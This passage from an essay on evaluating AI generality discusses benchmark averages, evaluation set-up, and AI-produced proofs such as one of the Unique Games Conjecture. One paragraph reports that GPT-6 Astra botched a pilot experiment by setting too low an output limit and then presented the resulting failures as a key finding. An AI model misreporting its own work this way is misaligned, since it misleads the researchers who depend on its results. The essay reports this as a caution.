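His warning about averages also applies to language models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index, but Lee found that it trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. A programmer who followed the overall ranking would have picked the weaker model for programming.

The same is true of his warning about set-up. People who evaluate LLMs choose the prompt, the tools and how much text a model may produce. The Center for AI Safety gave its newer models stronger supporting software, so the models themselves may not account for the whole rise to 15.8%. Castro has spent years warning human researchers about much the same error that GPT-6 Astra made when Hong and colleagues asked it to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned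 no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

### Results in mathematics

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics research, not benchmarks. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. A unique game is a list of rules about pairs of variables, in which choosing a value for one variable leaves exactly one allowed value for the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where almost all, but not all, of the rules can hold from games where almost none can, which means that there is probably no fast method. It follows that for many practical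 optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard too.

In a blog post about the release, *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found that the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code" for the proof. Another result in the release, about building quantum operations, went against what most experts had expected. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

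Most of Castro's complaints about scores don't apply to results like these. Nobody could have trained a model on the answer to an open problem, and picking convenient games or a flattering average can't make a proof more correct. An average would instead understate what may be one of the most impressive achievements in the history of AI. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it made progress on only 9% of them.

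The proofs still don't settle whether the models are general. A mathematical problem is stated precisely, and software can check a proposed proof, but much of the work at Epoch has neither advantage. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and many of its citations were irrelevant. Explaining a result clearly to colleagues is part of a mathematician's job, and the model was much worse at that than at finding the proof. The new construction is a sign of real invention by Hassabis's standard, but people had posed the conjecture.

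Legg's minimal AGI raises a different problem because it requires a system to do what most people can typically do. Hardly anyone alive could have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, so the proof is good evidence about the top of the range of human ability but surprisingly weak evidence about the middle. Failures such as misreading a cluttered chart or an experiment matter more for judging the middle of the range.

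Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of sceptics who dismiss each achievement as soon as AI reaches it and then name another that would impress them. Anyone who used Castro's paper to dismiss the proofs would deserve that criticism. It is fairer to set the test in advance, as Hassabis did with general relativity and Epoch did with its employee standard, and to count the result when a system passes.
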